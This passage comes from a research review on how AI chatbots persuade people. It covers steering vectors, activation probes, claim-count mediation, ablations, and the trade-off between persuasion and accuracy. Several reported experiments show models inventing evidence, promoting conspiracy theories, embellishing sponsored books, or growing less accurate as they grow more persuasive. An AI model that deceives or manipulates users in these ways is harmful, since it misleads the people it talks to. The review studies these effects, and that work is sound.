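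Steering may also change a model's tone without a matching change in its behavior. When Sun and Zhang steered for forgiveness, the model's answers sounded more forgiving, but its choices in several games became less forgiving. It would write about rebuilding trust and then send the other player a cautious $30. Researchers who check a persuasion vector only by asking whether the replies sound persuasive could similarly mistake persuasive-sounding replies for ones that persuade people.

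The most direct attempt to steer persuasion had little success. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would argue for a claim without being told to persuade. They tried vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then one made from 36 pairs of replies with and without a persuasion attempt. None of the four reliably increased the number of attempts, but fine-tuning on the truthful arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study raised the share of cases in which the model tried to persuade a simulated user of conspiracy claims from 23% to 59%.

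This comparison does not rule out that steering can affect persuasion. A vector made from 36 pairs is probably noisy, and Chang and colleagues tested only a few settings. They also measured how often the model tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded. A vector could make each attempt more effective without changing the number of attempts, or the reverse.

### Reading persuasion from activations

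Researchers can also use activations without changing them. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to detect something from a model's activations:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

It multiplies each activation in *h* by a weight in *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*. Training adjusts *w* and *b* on labelled examples and does not change the language model.

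Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as it read conversations in which one party tried to persuade the other. Separate probes estimated whether the persuasion was working, what kind of appeal the persuader was using, and the listener's personality. Training the probes took only about 100 artificial examples per class.

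The researchers then tested the probes on two collections of dialogues. In conversations between people about giving to charity, the probe for success was most accurate around the middle, where listeners usually announced their decision. In dialogues written by GPT models, it was most accurate in the last turn or two, because the simulated listeners tended not to give in until then. Simulated listeners may therefore give in at a different point from real people.

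In one conversation, the probe's estimated probability of success dropped sharply when the listener refused to donate. It rose again near the end when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes, although the listener had not changed their mind. The probe had apparently learned to associate pleasantness with persuasion.

That mistake illustrates a general problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, explains that an accurate probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies its target. Even if the probe detects the target itself, the model's later layers may never use that information.

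In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B. They used a second network to split the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

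Jaipersaud and colleagues probed a Llama model that had not written any of the dialogues, so its activations could not have caused the persuasion in them. The probes show that a model can recognise persuasion when it reads a conversation, but they don't identify what made the persuader effective. The links the researchers found between personality and types of appeal are correlations between the outputs of different probes.

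*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) identifies particular components inside a model through which a persuasive message leads the model to give a wrong answer. But in that work the model is the one being persuaded, and people may be persuaded in quite different ways.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a signal and then steering it is a stronger test than doing either alone. To apply this to persuasion, researchers would have to probe the model that does the persuading, add the direction they found to its activations at several strengths, and randomly assign people to the resulting versions. If opinions moved further as the strength increased, the direction would be a cause of persuasion. The researchers would still need to check what else the steering had changed in the model's replies.

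## Finding what in the conversation changes minds

A change to a model's training or design alters its messages, and the messages alter people's opinions. Researchers can measure the first step directly by randomly assigning people to two versions of the model, counting something in the messages, such as facts or questions, and comparing the averages. The second step is harder to measure because the model writes the facts and questions during the conversation, partly in response to the person it is trying to persuade.

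The usual method is mediation analysis, which divides a lever's effect into a part that passes through a chosen feature of the messages and a part that does not:

total effect = *a* × *b* + direct effect.

If the feature is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, then *a* is the number of claims the lever adds and *b* is how far each additional claim moves opinion. Random assignment makes the estimates of *a* and the total effect trustworthy, but not the estimate of *b*.

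Researchers could estimate *b* by comparing conversations with the same version of a model, but they would have to assume that nothing else makes some conversations both richer in claims and more persuasive. That assumption is doubtful, because someone curious about a subject will ask more questions, get more facts in reply, and perhaps be readier to change their mind anyway. Researchers could instead compare the averages for different versions. Randomly assigning people to versions spreads the curious ones evenly, but researchers must then assume that, apart from how many claims they make, the versions don't differ in any way that affects opinion.

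### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues compared averages in their *Science* study. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 fact-checkable claims from about 91,000 persuasive conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

In a preregistered analysis, the researchers then averaged the claim count and final opinion for each of the eight prompts. Prompts that produced more claims tended to move opinion further, with a correlation of 0.76. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

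With only eight prompts, the interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, so the prompts could lie almost exactly on a line or be scattered widely around it. The slope of 0.30 is more precise, but it probably depends heavily on the information prompt, which consistently produced the most claims. With the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, that prompt led to more than 25 claims per conversation, while the others led to fewer than 10. A prompt that far from the rest largely determines the line, so the slope may mostly reflect how it differs from the other seven.

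A further analysis covered all the randomised conditions, including different models and kinds of training. The researchers first predicted the claim count for each condition, then tested how well those predictions accounted for people's final opinions. They calculated

share explained = (*R*²claims − *R*²baseline) ÷ (*R*²upper − *R*²baseline),

where *R*² is the share of the variation in final opinions that a regression accounts for. The baseline regression used only people's initial opinions and which study they were in. The next one added the predicted claim count, and the last also added a direct prediction of how far each condition moved opinion. By this measure, claim count explained 44% of the variation that the conditions produced, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

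These percentages describe differences between conditions, which are a small part of the differences between people. They also include the effects of anything else correlated with claim count. A very small model that struggles to hold a conversation will probably make few claims and persuade few people, even if making few claims is not the reason it fails to persuade.

Claim counts from different experiments are also hard to compare. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that GPT-5.6 Terra made 2.01 claims per message, 2.9 times the average of 0.70 in the *Science* study. The researchers say the most obvious explanation is that the model is newer, but they can't be certain. Another explanation is that the 0.70 is an average over eight prompts and many weak models, while GPT-5.6 Terra always had the information prompt. It made about 8.5 claims per conversation, far fewer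 than the older GPT-4o made with that prompt.

### What the slope leaves out

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt also changes the tone, length and structure of replies. Suppose a prompt adds 5 claims per conversation and also makes the arguments better organised. If the better organisation moves opinion by 1.5 points and the added claims have no effect, the slope will still be 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.30 points per claim.

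More claims don't always go with more persuasion, either, as GPT-5's poor results with the information prompt showed.

The table checks the slope on a different lever by multiplying the change in claim count by 0.30 and comparing the result with the change in persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

| Comparison | Additional claims | Predicted gain in points | Measured gain in points |
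|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model selection, Llama models | 1.15 | 0.35 | 2.32 |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models in Study 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Most persuasive conditions, compared with the average | 16.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

For the Llama models, the additional claims account for only 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, or about 15%. Even at the top of the slope's interval, they account for 0.44 points. They would explain the whole gain only if each claim added 2 points, nearly seven times the estimate.

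The last row fits much better. It covers the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and personalisation used. These averaged 22.1 claims, compared with 5.6 overall. But this is a weak test, because many of those conversations probably used the information prompt, which also strongly influences the slope.

Hackenburg and colleagues treat the reward-model result as support for their explanation, because selecting replies with the reward model raised both claim count and persuasion. But the rise in claim count does not account for the size of the gain in persuasion. The reward model may have picked replies with better-chosen claims, a more suitable tone or a clearer answer to the user's objection. Better-chosen claims would still persuade through information, but counting claims would not detect them.

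### Removing one ingredient at a time

An ablation avoids some of these problems. Researchers remove one ingredient from a persuasive conversation and see whether the effect shrinks. They still need to check what else the removal changed, but they don't have to infer the ingredient's importance from naturally occurring differences.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used this method to study why talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. Across two experiments, 2,193 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. GPT-4 summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then had three rounds of conversation with an AI that argued against the belief, and rated the same sentence again.

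The first experiment had 333 people in the full version and between 127 and 164 in each of the others. The table leaves out two versions that changed only how the researchers measured belief. Neither change made a detectable difference. The last column adjusts for people's initial belief.

| Version | Average fall in belief | Difference from full version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 10.9 | |
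| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| People told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect, by about two-thirds. The true reduction may be somewhat larger, because this experiment had no control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, so some of the 3.8 points may not be due to persuasion.

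Although the researchers call this version "No Facts", its instructions also banned critical thinking, alternative explanations and every other strategy based on reasons. The AI could still say that the theory was false. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The AI also used many more stories and analogies, and 91% of its first messages asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Some people may have found this irritating or irrelevant. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing facts and reasoning with stories and emotional appeals, which could be larger than the effect of removing facts alone. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they removed several related features at once.

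The other results are less conclusive than they look, because each comparison had 80% power to detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect. Telling people about the AI's aim, for example, could have reduced the effect by up to 6 points. This is compatible with the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, where disclosing the aim and the chatbot's instructions halved the change in opinion. Costello and colleagues show that several ingredients are unnecessary for a large effect, but each could still contribute a few points.

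### A mediation estimate that is too large

Costello and colleagues also looked in the messages for what might explain the effect of the No Facts instructions. GPT-4o rated the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. A score one standard deviation higher for facts and evidence was associated with a fall in belief 4.9 points larger, and for sources and experts the difference was 3.2 points. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with the change in belief.

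The sizes of these effects are hard to believe, although the analysis looks like strong evidence for facts. According to the analysis, the drop in facts and evidence made the No Facts version 11.1 points less persuasive, but that version was only about 7 points less persuasive overall. The researchers report that the 11.1 points are 69% of the losses through all five groups, so those losses total about 16 points. For the overall loss to be only 7 points, the No Facts instructions would have to have made the AI about 9 points more persuasive in some other way.

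More likely, the analysis overstates how much each strategy contributes. Even the AI's first message responds to what the person has written. If someone's belief rests on a specific mistake, the AI can easily rebut it with evidence, and the person may also find the belief easier to give up. The message then scores highly for evidence in a conversation that would have weakened the belief anyway.

People who changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them. This agrees with the ablation. But people can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and the researchers asked for their reasons only after the final rating.

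### Campaigning without facts

Conspiracy theories might be a special case because a single piece of evidence can contradict them directly, whereas preferences between politicians also depend on values and loyalty. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested a similar ablation before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to an AI that supported one of two leading candidates, and instructed some of these AIs to avoid facts, evidence and reasoning.

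The table shows how far apart the two opposing AIs left people's preferences on a scale from 0 to 100, because neither experiment compared these groups with people who had no persuasive conversation. A gap of 10 points means each AI moved people by about 5 points on average.

| Experiment | People | Gap with facts | Gap without facts | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) |
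| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) |

Removing facts and reasoning cut the gap by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. Removing personalisation in the Polish experiment reduced it by only 1.6 points, which was not significant.

As in the conspiracy experiment, the AIs had to argue in some other way, which may have been counterproductive. When the AI supporting Karol Nawrocki avoided facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards the opposing candidate. Part of this shift could be ordinary drift towards the middle, since supporters started near one end of the scale. But a weak argument may also have put them off, and if so, the ablation overstates how much the facts contributed.

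Together, the two studies give good evidence that facts and reasoning are a large part of what makes these conversations persuasive. Neither shows how many facts an AI needs, because both compare an ordinary amount with almost none.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In their contest between AI systems and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues reduced the amount of information the AI gave without banning it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. In the constrained version, it wrote 55 words on average and waited about 92 seconds, close to the pace of elite debaters.

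Models don't reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. The new target was

(*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*),

where *E* is the length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already completed. Suppose they want 51 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through. The new target is (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, which brings the final average to 51 if the model follows it.

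The constraint cut claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). Conversations had almost the same number of turns with and without it, so the effect did not shrink because people left sooner. People's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 or 7 points, and the AI seemed more human to them.

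Hackenburg and colleagues interpret these ratings as a sign that the constraint mainly affected information. The pattern supports this, but people may also rate an AI's arguments lower because they found it less persuasive. The delay could matter too, because it gives people a minute and a half to think of objections. The researchers suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may normally leave people little time to do so. Testing short messages without a delay, and long messages with one, would show how much each change contributed.

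The researchers also compared average claim count with persuasive effect across 13 groups, including ordinary people, debaters and different AI models. The logarithm of claim count accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups. Claim count also predicted persuasion better than word count in an analysis that included both. But the groups differed in many other ways, such as skill, preparation and knowledge.

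A comparison within the experiment shows that the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The constrained AI made about 12, yet it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The debaters must have got more persuasion from each claim or persuaded people in other ways.

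### Why brevity cost so little in one study

Making the AI brief did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness in the conspiracy experiment, but a length limit and a delay together removed almost a third of its effect in the contest with human experts. The table compares the two experiments. The word counts for the contest are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the average message length by the average number of turns.

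| Version | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy study, full version | 1,226 | 26.2 | 21 |
| Conspiracy study, brief version | 588 | 17.7 | 30 |
| Contest, ordinary AI | about 1,900 | 37 | 19 |
| Contest, constrained AI | about 350 | 12 | 34 |

When Costello and colleagues asked the AI to be brief, it mostly dropped friendly remarks and kept its evidence. It wrote 52% fewer words but made only 32% fewer claims, so its replies had more claims per word. This helps to explain why the effect persisted. But the constrained AI's replies also had more claims per word, so this alone can't explain why the results differ.

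A more important difference is the size of the cut. The constrained AI lost two-thirds of its claims, while the brief version lost one-third. If the persuasive effect follows the logarithm of claim count, as in the analysis of the 13 groups, the contest result can be used to predict the loss from brevity:

4.2 × log(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ log(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.5 points.

The conspiracy experiment was too small to detect a loss of 1.5 points reliably. Its interval runs from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 6.9, so the predicted loss of 1.5 is just compatible with the result. The slope of 0.30 points per claim fits less well. It predicts a loss of about 2.6 points for the brief version, which is outside the interval, and a loss of 7.5 for the constrained AI, but the measured loss was 4.2. Additional claims therefore seem to matter less when a conversation already contains many.

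The tasks also differed. In the conspiracy study, people had given their reasons before the conversation, so the AI could aim its evidence at them from the first message. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation (interval 58% to 101%). The contest covered broad policies on which people may have had many different doubts, so the AI may have needed more claims to address the ones that mattered. The brief version was also much less restricted than the constrained AI. It wrote about 196 words per reply, more than three times as many, and had no added delay.

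### Whether it matters who states the facts

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) tested whether people are persuaded because they see an AI as knowledgeable or impartial, whatever it writes. One change was to describe the AI as an expert without mentioning that it was an AI, and another was to make it sound more human. The researchers found no evidence that either change made the AI less persuasive, and they concluded that the persuasion comes from the facts and evidence.

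Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people, and found that each additional point of trust in AI on a 7-point scale went with about 2.1 points more persuasion. People with low trust still moved by 10.7 points, so the conversations' effect doesn't depend on people deferring to the AI. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so people who trust AI more may also differ in other ways.

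Changing what people believe about an AI can make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in an experiment where ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. In every group, ChatGPT had the same basic instruction to persuade people to adopt academic economists' view. Disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions has a similar effect. Facts may therefore account for much of an AI's persuasiveness only when people have no particular reason to distrust it.

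*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) directly tested two other explanations, customisation and active engagement. Neither messages customised to the reader nor interactions meant to make people think the issue through were clearly more persuasive than generic messages. This agrees with the small effect of personalisation in the *Science* study, but not with its finding that conversations were clearly more persuasive than single messages. The *Science* study was much larger, so it could detect smaller differences.

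### How more claims could persuade

Even if additional claims do change minds, it isn't clear why. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons and say they can't distinguish between them using their data.

The simplest explanation is that each claim gives a person one more reason to support a policy and moves them slightly towards it. If every claim had the same effect, the constrained AI's result would imply about 0.17 points per claim (4.2 ÷ 25), with a further 7 or 8 points coming from the rest of the conversation. Claims that overlap with earlier ones would add less.

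It is also possible that most claims do nothing and one happens to answer the doubt that matters to this person. If each claim has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of claims. That gives 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. A persuader who knew the person's main doubt in advance could do as well with a single claim.

Alternatively, people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging each one. A long list would then persuade them even if the arguments in it were weak.

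All three explanations are consistent with an effect that rises with the number of claims and then levels off, so measuring that curve more precisely won't distinguish between them. Researchers need experiments for which the explanations predict different results.

| Change to the conversation | If each claim adds a little | If one claim hits | If the number is a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace relevant claims with the same number of trivial ones | Effect falls | Effect falls | Effect mostly survives |
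| Make only the claim that best answers the person's main doubt | Effect mostly disappears | Effect mostly survives | Effect mostly disappears |

Tests like these require tighter control over content than a prompt such as "use facts" allows. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) comes closer to this. Its six conditions vary how confident an AI response sounds and how much detail it contains, defined by the number of facts, citations and statistics. This separates information from confidence, which a general instruction to be persuasive might change together. But the study still changes facts, citations and statistics as a group, so it can't show which of them matters.

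Researchers would need to vary length separately from the number of claims, because a text with more claims must either be longer or contain more claims per word. They could write short and long replies with either few or many claims, and assign people to the four combinations at random. With as much noise as in the *Science* study, about 1,840 people in total would be enough to detect 2-point main effects of both claim count and length. The long replies with few claims would need padding, so the researchers would also have to check that people did not find them tedious.

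Existing results count against the idea that the number of claims matters only as a signal. Reward-model selection added more than 2 points of persuasion with about one additional claim, and the coached debaters matched the constrained AI with fewer than half as many claims. Both results suggest that the choice of claims, or their presentation, matters as well as the number. They don't show whether a good choice of claims works by adding several useful reasons or by including the one reason that persuades a particular person.

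## Checking whether more persuasive models are less accurate

A change that makes a model more persuasive may have side effects, and researchers have studied loss of accuracy the most. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *Science* that the prompting and post-training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. To measure accuracy, they had to judge the truth of 466,769 claims, far more than people could check by hand.

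### Grading the claims

GPT-4o extracted the claims. A version of it with web search then looked up each one, scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and gave a short justification with links. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did.

The two professional fact-checkers who counted the claims in 198 messages also scored those claims for accuracy. The average of their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84, close to the 0.87 for claim counts. Individually, their scores correlated with the model's at 0.69 and 0.84, and with each other's at 0.67, so the model's scores agreed with each professional's at least as well as the two professionals' scores agreed with each other.

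The correlation would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers chose messages with accuracy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, whereas most real messages score near the top, where differences are smaller and harder to detect. If the scores of real messages varied half as much and the checker's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would be about 0.61. The lower correlation matters little for comparing groups, because random errors average out over thousands of claims.

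Errors that favour one model over another do not average out, and the test could not detect them. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the checker is equally reliable on claims from Grok-3 or Llama. The checker is an OpenAI model, like several of the models it graded. It may make the same factual mistakes as they do and so miss errors that it would catch in another company's model, although searching the web should help. A uniform bias towards OpenAI models can't explain the gap between the two releases of GPT-4o, since OpenAI made both.

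The scores also changed between studies. The checker rated 70% of GPT-4.5's claims accurate in Study 2 and 81% in Study 3, although the issues came from the same list. The figure for the older GPT-4o rose from 80% to 89%. The cause is unclear, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which reused the procedure, warns that results may differ between studies because the information available online changes. Comparing models within a study is therefore safer. The *Science* paper's statement that more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate holds for Study 2, but the figure in Study 3 was 19%.

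### Accuracy lever by lever

The table compares each lever's effect on persuasion with its effect on the share of claims rated accurate, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, chat-tuned models | +1.83 | +5.0 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward-model selection, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
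| Newer instead of older GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Information prompt instead of the others, newer GPT-4o | +3.5 | −16.2 |

More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among the chat-tuned models, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, with accuracy rising from 40% for the smallest Qwen to 74% for the largest Llama. Reward-model selection, the information prompt and OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each increased persuasiveness but reduced accuracy.

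Fine-tuning seems to have made the Llama models 4.89 points more accurate, but part of that gain may come from a difference in prompts. The fine-tuned versions never received the information prompt, which the other versions received in one of every eight conversations. If the prompt reduced Llama's accuracy as much as it reduced the newer GPT-4o's, its absence would account for about 2 points of the gain.

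The information prompt lowered the accuracy of all four models in Study 3, but by very different amounts. In each cell below, the first figure is for the other seven prompts and the second is for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Persuasive effect | Accuracy of the added claims (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 | 82% |
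| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 | 66% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 | 54% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 | 28% |

The last column shows the estimated accuracy of the additional claims, assuming that the model would still have made its usual claims with their usual accuracy. On that assumption, only about half of the newer GPT-4o's additional claims were accurate, probably because a model asked for many facts starts with those it can recall reliably and then adds others it recalls less reliably.

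The number of accurate claims can rise even when their share falls. With the information prompt, people talking to the newer GPT-4o heard about 17 accurate claims instead of 7, and about 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

These shares are averages over the conversations that contain at least one claim. This excludes about a quarter of the Study 3 conversations under the other prompts but almost none under the information prompt, so the two groups are not fully comparable. However, this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 16 points.

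### Whether false claims persuade

False claims could make a model more persuasive, because a model that can invent evidence can produce a statistic that exactly fits its argument. They could also be a by-product, if asking a model for more claims makes it more persuasive and also leads it to go beyond the facts it can state reliably.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in Study 2 by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this reduced accuracy by 2.51 points and changed persuasion by −0.73 points, which was not significant (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28). They take this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of persuasiveness rather than a cause of it.

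The test was weak because the instruction lowered the share of claims the checker rated accurate by only 2.51 points, to 73%. The information prompt produced about 9 claims per conversation in Study 2, so this drop means roughly one more false claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were very persuasive, such a small increase would have had little effect.

The researchers also compared all their randomised conditions using the regression

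change in opinion = *a* + *b* × claims + *c* × inaccurate claims.

Because the equation already includes the total number of claims, *c* is the difference in persuasion when an inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one. A positive *c* would mean that inaccurate claims were associated with more persuasion than accurate ones, but *c* was not significantly positive in any study. In Study 3, *b* was 0.31 and *c* was −0.30, so each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none.

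That doesn't show that false claims fail to persuade, because the researchers did not randomly assign accuracy. Grok-3 made many false claims and was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, but the two models also differ in many other ways. In the first conversation of Study 1, *b* was 1.21 and *c* was −3.45. If these values were causal effects, one false claim would undo the effect of almost two true ones. A more plausible explanation for the estimates is that the smallest models made many errors and also argued badly.

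In the 2026 contest between AI systems and human experts, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. With so few groups, this is weak evidence that the false claims contributed, but it does not suggest that they were useless.

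Listeners in the contest could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. The 0.05 correlation may understate how well listeners detected inaccuracy, since the checker makes mistakes and people can doubt a statistic without thinking that anyone lied. But if listeners rarely notice false claims, there is little reason to expect them to be much less persuasive than true ones.

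### Requiring the AI to be truthful

A stronger test would change accuracy by much more than 2.5 points. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in the first two experiments and required accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

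The table shows how far belief moved toward the AI's position on a scale from 0 to 100. A claim counts as false here if a web-searching model scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | False claims | Arguing against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence | 13.6 | 26.5% | 12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | 11.9 | 22.8% | 12.9 | 4.5% |
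| Standard, must be truthful | 4.6 | 5.9% | 11.0 | 4.0% |

The truthfulness instruction reduced the standard model's power to promote conspiracy theories by about 60% but had no detectable effect on its power to argue against them.

Part of the loss came from the AI not trying to promote the theory it was supposed to promote. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. Since the overall average was a rise of 4.6 points, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other conversations. So roughly 4 of the 7.3 points lost came from weaker arguments, and 3 came from the AI not arguing for the theory.

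A drop in the number of claims can't explain the weaker arguments, because the average number of concrete claims about the theory hardly changed, from 12.6 to 12.0 per conversation. The false claims may have helped persuade people, although in the second experiment the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. Those conversations may have been about theories with more true evidence for the AI to use. Alternatively, the instruction to be truthful may have made the AI more cautious in tone or more willing to mention contrary evidence, and either could weaken an argument even if the number of false claims stayed the same.

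Costello and colleagues recruited the samples separately instead of randomising people between the experiments, and the average age was 59 in the second and 48 in the third. The third sample was probably not harder to persuade in general, because arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. The researchers did not preregister the third experiment separately, but they repeated the second one's registered design and changed only the instructions.

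These results need not conflict with the political ones. The checking model rated 91% of the conspiracy theories false, so an AI restricted to the truth had little good evidence for them. Most policy proposals have some true evidence on each side, so a truthfulness requirement should reduce persuasion less on policy. Researchers could test this by adding the requirement to the information prompt in a random half of policy conversations.

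A fourth experiment tested four commercial models, again allowing them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points, and 89% of its claims were false. Grok 4 came between them on both measures. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The comparison can't isolate the effect of false claims because commercial models differ in other ways too, but the model with the most false claims was not the most persuasive.

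Some evidence also suggests that true positions are easier to argue for. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) assigned persuaders to true or false positions. In an exploratory analysis, the odds that a language model succeeded were about 1.7 times as high when its position was true. Persuaders with false positions conceded much more often, and excluding the conversations where they conceded left the advantage just short of significance. The preregistered analyses found only limited evidence that true positions had an advantage.

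Checking claims one at a time also misses ways of misleading people with true statements, so a model could score high on accuracy and still leave a false impression. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, chatbots told to push sponsored books rarely invented facts about them. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others, but embellishment was 43 points more common. The chatbots also attached caveats and warnings to the other books much more often.

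### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive and how accurate a model would be with the best settings of all their levers. They could not just pick the combination with the highest measured effect, because a combination tested on few people can come first by luck. If 200 combinations were equally persuasive and each was tested on about 100 people, the noise in Study 2 would still make the top one appear about 4 points better than average.

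They avoided this problem with cross-fitting, which chooses the combination using some of the data and measures its effect in the rest. They divided the data into parts and predicted the effects in each part with a random forest fitted to the others. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data into groups, here by study, model, training, prompt and personalisation. They then reported how far opinions had actually moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects.

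The average effect in the 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed, it was about 26 points. The preprint gives an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the published version gives 22.5 and 30.0%. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. The 500 conversations therefore contained between 6 and 7 inaccurate claims each, on average, compared with about one across all conditions.

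Most of the 15.9 points came from the choice of model and prompt. In Study 3, with the information prompt, GPT-4.5 had an effect of 15.5 points and the newer version of GPT-4o had an effect of 15.4. Both figures are averages over conversations with and without reward-model selection and personalisation. The estimate of 15.9 comes from only 500 conversations and is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way, so reward-model selection and personalisation may have added little or nothing.

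Those two models also show that equally persuasive systems can differ in accuracy. With the same prompt, 72% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 62% of the newer GPT-4o's. A campaign that chose GPT-4.5 would have made fewer false claims without being measurably less persuasive.

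## How far the findings carry: actions, time, other people and newer models

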